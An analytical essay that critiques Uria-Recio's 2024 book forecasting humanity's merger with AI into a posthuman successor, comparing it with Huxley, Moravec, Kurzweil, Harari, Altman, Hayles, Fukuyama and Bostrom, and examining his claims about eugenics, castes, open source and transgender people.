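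According to Shortform, Uria-Recio argues that authoritarian governments working with private companies are generally the ones with the money to run eugenics programmes. He compares such programmes with those of Nazi Germany and the United States. The American example counts against his argument, because the United States was a democracy when its states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws during the twentieth century. A modern programme would not need a government either, since parents choosing embryos at private clinics could produce some of the same results without being ordered to.

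In an extract on Goodreads, Uria-Recio writes that "Authoritarian forms of government go hand-in-hand with the development of AI." His evidence in the TheAIML interview was Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political advertising. This is a weak example, since researchers have found little evidence that its methods changed many votes. AI surveillance would have been a better example, because it lets a state watch far more people than it could hire officials to watch. But even that shows only that AI makes authoritarian rule easier. The United States and China have both led in AI under very different governments.

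### His claim to neutrality

Uria-Recio says he does not judge posthumanity. After noticing his interviewer at TheAIML react to the idea of merging, he said he "deliberately" avoided calling things good or bad in the book, particularly the interlace. He presents himself as describing what is coming.

Uria-Recio does make some value judgments. In the same interview, he listed castes, authoritarianism and the end of human work as negatives, and he called censorship undesirable. He also described the interlace as "the next step in our development", which makes it sound like progress. But he could judge the transition while staying neutral about where it ends, just as a demographer can have opinions about pensions without approving of the ageing population they forecast.

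The survival advice is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because Uria-Recio takes a side by calling the result of merging survival. He expects merging to end in beings that are no longer human, and his critics would dispute whether people "survive" as such beings. He might say that the advice is conditional, like telling someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. That would be a good answer if everyone agreed on what counted as survival, but someone who thinks a posthuman successor would replace us has no reason to follow the advice.

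### What open source could change

Uria-Recio told TheAIML that in the book he considers open source, in which developers publish their software for anyone to use and modify, "likely the most favourable path forward" for controlling superintelligence. He had compared it with several other approaches, including the written constitution that Anthropic uses to guide its model and OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, a few months after the interview, which gives some support to his reluctance to leave the matter to companies.

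Alongside this preference, Uria-Recio wants rules for AI but distrusts many of the people who would write them. His podcast description of the book's epilogue lists regulation, international cooperation, retraining and social safety nets. It also mentions his suspicion that the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, might use AI to shape society against the interests of individuals and nations. The notes to another interview with him, El Podcast's *How AI Will Shape Our Future & How to Stay Ahead*, mention dystopian outcomes if governments fail to regulate AI properly.

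Open source fits that outlook. If a few companies or governments controlled the best AI, they could decide who got it and on what terms, which would make the ruling caste he describes much easier to establish. Widely available systems would give everyone else an alternative. Outsiders could also study these systems for flaws, although no one can read a model's values directly from its weights.

Uria-Recio did not address some drawbacks of open-source models. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Authoritarian governments can download it too. When his interviewer raised the risks of the approach, Uria-Recio agreed, then remarked that Google's Gemini, which was in the news for other reasons, was not open source.

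Open source would also do little about the inequality he describes. His castes arise because enhancements cost too much for most people, and free software does not cover the cost of brain surgery or gene therapy. Public funding would be a more direct remedy.

If the end point is fixed, as Uria-Recio maintains in the Neanderthal passage, open source cannot prevent it. It could still affect how people live during the centuries before then, which is a good reason to care about it. Rainey and Hochberg think people can steer the process itself. Uria-Recio could agree and still believe that some successor will come, since a successor that lived alongside humans and kept their values would be very different from one that kept only a trace of our DNA. But he would then have to say that some successors are better than others, a judgement he says the book avoids.

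## How does his vision compare with earlier transhumanist thought?

Most of what Uria-Recio predicts was published before his 2024 book, some of it decades earlier, but earlier transhumanists were more willing to say which successors to humanity would be worth having. His ideas most resemble those of Julian Huxley, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Yuval Noah Harari, though the resemblance does not show whom he took them from. In his interview with TheAIML, he discussed Elon Musk and several AI companies but did not name any of these four writers.

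### Huxley's humans who stay human

Huxley was a British biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. In *Transhumanism*, a short 1957 essay, he defined his new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He thought most people lived far below their capacity. He wanted to change that through education, better surroundings and what he called techniques of spiritual development, and did not mention implants or edited genes.

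Uria-Recio expects successors who are no longer human, whereas Huxley wrote of "man remaining man". Their views are closer than that phrase suggests, because Huxley ended by predicting an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of "Pekin man", an ancient population that biologists now class as a different species, *Homo erectus*. He was comparing ways of living rather than bodies, but such a large change seems hard to reconcile with "man remaining man".

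Huxley and Uria-Recio differ more over choice. Huxley wrote that humans had become managing director of evolution without being asked and could not refuse the job. But they could still choose what to do with it, since the species could transcend itself "if it wishes". In Uria-Recio's account, people have some influence over how a successor to humanity arrives but cannot prevent it.

Uria-Recio is more careful about eugenics than Huxley and treats it as a danger. Huxley called for a policy aimed at the "quality of people, not mere quantity", and two years later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

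Huxley and Uria-Recio both also give their subject a religious side. Huxley offered a creed, "I believe in transhumanism", and hoped people would cultivate their own inner lives. Uria-Recio expects people to look outside themselves and, according to Shortform, thinks that connecting a brain to AI could take on a sacred quality. His view is closer to that of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that evolution was drawing minds together towards God, though Teilhard did not think that engineers would build a god. The philosopher Luca Possati, in Daily Philosophy's *Luca Possati on Transhumanism*, counts Teilhard as a transhumanist although Teilhard never used the word "transhuman".

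### Moravec's heirs without bodies

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected intelligent machines to replace biological humans and carry on their culture. In *Mind Children* (1988), he drew on the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's theory that life began in clay crystals and DNA took over later. Moravec thought a similar change was coming, in which machines would pass knowledge to one another and heredity would no longer need DNA. He regarded these machines as humanity's children and was content for them to surpass humans. He thought people who wanted to join them could upload their minds.

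Uria-Recio's main change to Moravec's picture is to add a bodily link between us and our successor. His successor descends from people who took AI into their bodies, so it is related to us by more than culture and sounds more like family.

The link may not last, however. In Shortform's account of the book's most distant future, AI and highly intelligent human minds live together in digital realms, while robots and cyborgs manage energy and reshape other worlds. The combined entity has spread across the universe and lies dormant. None of this requires human DNA, and most of it would fit Moravec's vision. The Neanderthal comparison would then apply only to a middle stage.

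Shortform doesn't explain the dormancy. Anders Sandberg and colleagues suggested in 2017 that advanced civilisations might sleep until the universe grew colder, when computing would take less energy. Uria-Recio may have had something similar in mind.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil is an American inventor who popularised "the singularity", his name for the point at which technological change becomes fast enough to transform human life. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), according to Sarosiek's *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia* (2025).

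Kurzweil can give dates because he thinks technology improves exponentially, with each advance making the next one easier to design. Uria-Recio sees booms and slumps in the same history, so he gives no dates. Kurzweil has the better record on AI so far. His date of 2029 looked eccentric in 2005, but some forecasters now expect superhuman AI by about then. His 2045 date for the merger has much less support, because it requires a link between the brain and cloud computing, and Sarosiek calls the neuroscience behind that link purely speculative.

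Sarosiek also complains that Kurzweil treats moral problems as ones that engineering can solve. Kurzweil stages a dialogue with a sceptic called Cassandra, who asks whether a machine will exceed all human capabilities by 2029, and he replies "Correct." Uria-Recio does better here, because he professes neutrality about the merger and spends a good part of his book on what could go wrong.

Kurzweil also maintains that the merged beings will still be human, even those without biological bodies, because he sees humans as the species that goes beyond its limits. He and Uria-Recio could therefore disagree about whether the same being was human. Their disagreement is partly about what the word "human" means, but it matters to anyone deciding whether merging would count as surviving.

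### Harari's three routes

Harari, an Israeli historian, wrote in *Homo Deus* (2016) that people might upgrade themselves through biological engineering, cyborg engineering or the creation of non-organic beings. Uria-Recio covers the same ground in his chapters on cyborgs, synthetic biology and mind uploading. Shortform reports that he also discusses "Dataism", Harari's name for a belief system that values the flow of information above all else. The journalist David Brooks had used the term in 2013, but Harari made it famous.

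This is the best sign that any of the earlier writers influenced him, but it is not conclusive, because Shortform credits nobody for the term. The three routes were already common ideas by then. Roussel (2017) listed almost the same set when describing what transhumanists hope to become: a cybernetic organism, a digital being without a body, or a new biological species.

Earlier writers also described castes like Uria-Recio's. Harari warned that upgrades could divide humanity into biological castes. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver had imagined rich families engineering their embryos for generations, until their descendants could no longer have children with everyone else. Uria-Recio ranks people by how far they have integrated with AI rather than by their genes.

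Harari wrote that his scenarios were possibilities rather than prophecies, but Diéguez told Telos (2025) that Harari accepts exaggerated promises as if they were inevitable. That criticism applies more to Uria-Recio, who says outright that the ending will be the same whatever happens.

### Merging as protection

The case for merging as a defence against AI was familiar in Silicon Valley by 2017. Musk, who had started Neuralink the year before, argued that even friendly AI would leave people behind, partly because typing and speaking are slow ways to exchange information with computers. He thought a fast connection between brain and computer would let people keep up.

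OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out much of what Uria-Recio later wrote in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. Altman thought the merger had already begun, with phones directing what people do and search engines determining what they think. He expected it to be gradual and wrote that it "probably cannot be stopped". It might involve electrodes in the brain or simply a close friendship with a chatbot. He considered it "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, and he wanted everybody on one team.

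His argument has a gap because humans already belong to one species and still fight over dominance all the time, so joining humans to AI would not by itself make them allies. Altman did say the members of the team should care about one another's well-being, but someone would have to bring that about separately.

Uria-Recio supports the same advice with colonial history instead. Altman saw two possible futures, one in which people work out a successful merge and one in which they serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over control.) Altman wanted to achieve the first and avoid the second. Uria-Recio loses this distinction in his Neanderthal passage, where both lead to the same long-term outcome.

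Altman's language has since softened. In June 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", in a post quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. By May 2026 he wanted tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", a statement The Nation (2026) contrasted with his older essay. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, keeps to the original idea and presents a faster fusion with machines as one of the breakthroughs people will need to keep their grasp on the world.

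Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean the extinction of our species. Altman could reply that a merged humanity is still humanity, but Uria-Recio can't make that argument because he has said that our descendants will no longer count as human.

Andy Clark, co-author of the notebook argument, takes a calmer view of phones and chatbots. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources. People have done this with writing for thousands of years, without implants. One of his examples is Go, where human players began to make more original moves after AI surpassed them.

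Clark's account supports Uria-Recio's claim that people and machines have already begun to merge, but it also makes the merger much less remarkable. If people have been hybrids since they first made notes, then thousands of years of hybrid thinking have produced no new species, and a smartphone is weak evidence that one is coming.

### The two meanings of posthumanism

Moravec's work is a clear example of posthumanism as a forecast. N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), one of the best-known books of posthumanist philosophy, began as a protest against him. Hayles opens the book by recalling that the idea of uploading minds in Moravec's *Mind Children* struck her as a nightmare, because she could not believe that a mind would stay the same once it left its body.

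Hayles's title, *How We Became Posthuman*, is in the past tense because people can become posthuman in her sense without surgery. They do so when they stop thinking of themselves as self-contained individuals controlled by conscious will. *Bacteria to AI* (2025) takes this further and, according to Reality Studies, finds cognition in plants, bacteria and machines as well as in humans.

Hayles also hopes for a closer relationship with AI, which she calls "symbiosis". On the podcast The Good Robot, she illustrated it with the cattle egret, a bird that eats insects off a cow's back. Both animals benefit and remain separate species. Uria-Recio's interlace ends in a single line of descent, whereas the symbiosis Hayles wants doesn't require a new species.

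Uria-Recio mixes the two meanings of "posthumanist" when he attributes the forecast of a new species to "posthumanist philosophers". The sentence would have been accurate if he had written "many transhumanists". His wording wrongly implies that his prediction has the support of a school of thought that largely rejects it.

### The transgender claim

Long before Uria-Recio called the transgender movement the first widely accepted form of transhumanism, Martine Rothblatt had connected the two subjects more carefully. Rothblatt is a transgender woman and an American entrepreneur who founded the company behind Sirius satellite radio. In *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2011), she argued that a person's gender does not depend on the shape of their body, and that being a person does not depend on having a biological body. A conscious digital mind could therefore claim the same respect as anyone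 else. Because her argument is about rights, it does not depend on whether changing gender enhances anyone, and one can accept her claim about gender while rejecting her claim about digital minds.

Uria-Recio's historical claim about transgender people doesn't fit his own definition of transhumanism. Hormones and surgery don't give a transgender person an ability that other humans lack, and many transgender people have neither. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the modern transhumanist movement, uses a similar test. According to Thomas (2024) in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Bostrom would call someone transhuman only if at least one of their capacities greatly exceeded anything current humans can do.

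The transgender movement isn't transhumanist on the strict definition, but he could use a looser one. According to Shortform, he cites the movement as an example of how people can transcend biological constraints, and medical transition does change some things that biology would otherwise settle. But so do vaccines, contraceptive pills and IVF, which became widely accepted much earlier, so the movement wouldn't be the first on the looser definition. It is also doubtful that the movement is "widely accepted". In a 2022 Pew survey, 60% of American adults said that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman.

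Someone could defend both gender transition and enhancement by appealing to what transhumanists call "morphological freedom", the right to modify one's body or to refuse modification. But the right to refuse fits badly with a forecast in which those who refuse are less likely to survive.

### Dignity, equality and money

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, made the best-known case against posthumanity in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that people who differ enormously in talent and strength still have equal rights because they share a human essence. He called this essence "Factor X" and said it could not be reduced to reason, language or any other single trait. He warned that if biotechnology changed it in some people, they might claim more rights than the rest.

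Fukuyama never says exactly what Factor X is, so nobody can tell which alteration would destroy it. Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that posthumans could also have dignity, both in the sense of full moral status and in the sense of admirable qualities. He pointed out that a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman, yet our medicine and machines have not taken away our moral worth. Societies have also extended equal status to people they once excluded, and they could do so again.

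This answers the objection that posthumans would lack dignity. It doesn't fully answer the worry about everyone else, who might have equal worth and still be at the mercy of far more powerful people. Bostrom doubted that humanity would divide into two camps, and expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with those who had none. Uria-Recio expects castes instead. He shares Fukuyama's fear of inequality but doesn't conclude, as Fukuyama does, that governments should stop the technologies that would cause it.

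Alexander Thomas, a film-maker and academic, criticizes the economy that produces the technology. He argues that transhumanists discuss enhancement without considering its social context, even though companies will develop and sell it under advanced capitalism. He expects "transcendent conformity" rather than the plurality transhumanists promise, in which each person chooses what to become. That could happen if employers preferred workers with a memory implant, because people who exercised their freedom to refuse one would have trouble finding a job.

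This criticism applies less to Uria-Recio than to Kurzweil. He expects the rich to get enhancements first, and he knows the trade in personal data from working in telecoms. But he mostly asks who will be able to afford enhancements, while Thomas's argument is about who decides which ones are developed in the first place. A company might find it more profitable to sell an implant that makes people work longer than one that makes them kinder, and subsidies for poorer buyers would only spread the first kind further.

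Thomas also objects to transhumanists' values because he thinks they reduce life to information processing and intelligence, which AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2025) describes as "a kind of IQ fetishism". Uria-Recio's argument is partly open to this objection. He expects people to worship a more intelligent computer system because they would see anything superior to them as divine. He may be right about how people would behave, but he does not explain why being more intelligent would make the system superior. Huxley, who wanted people to have deeper inner lives, would not have accepted that assumption.
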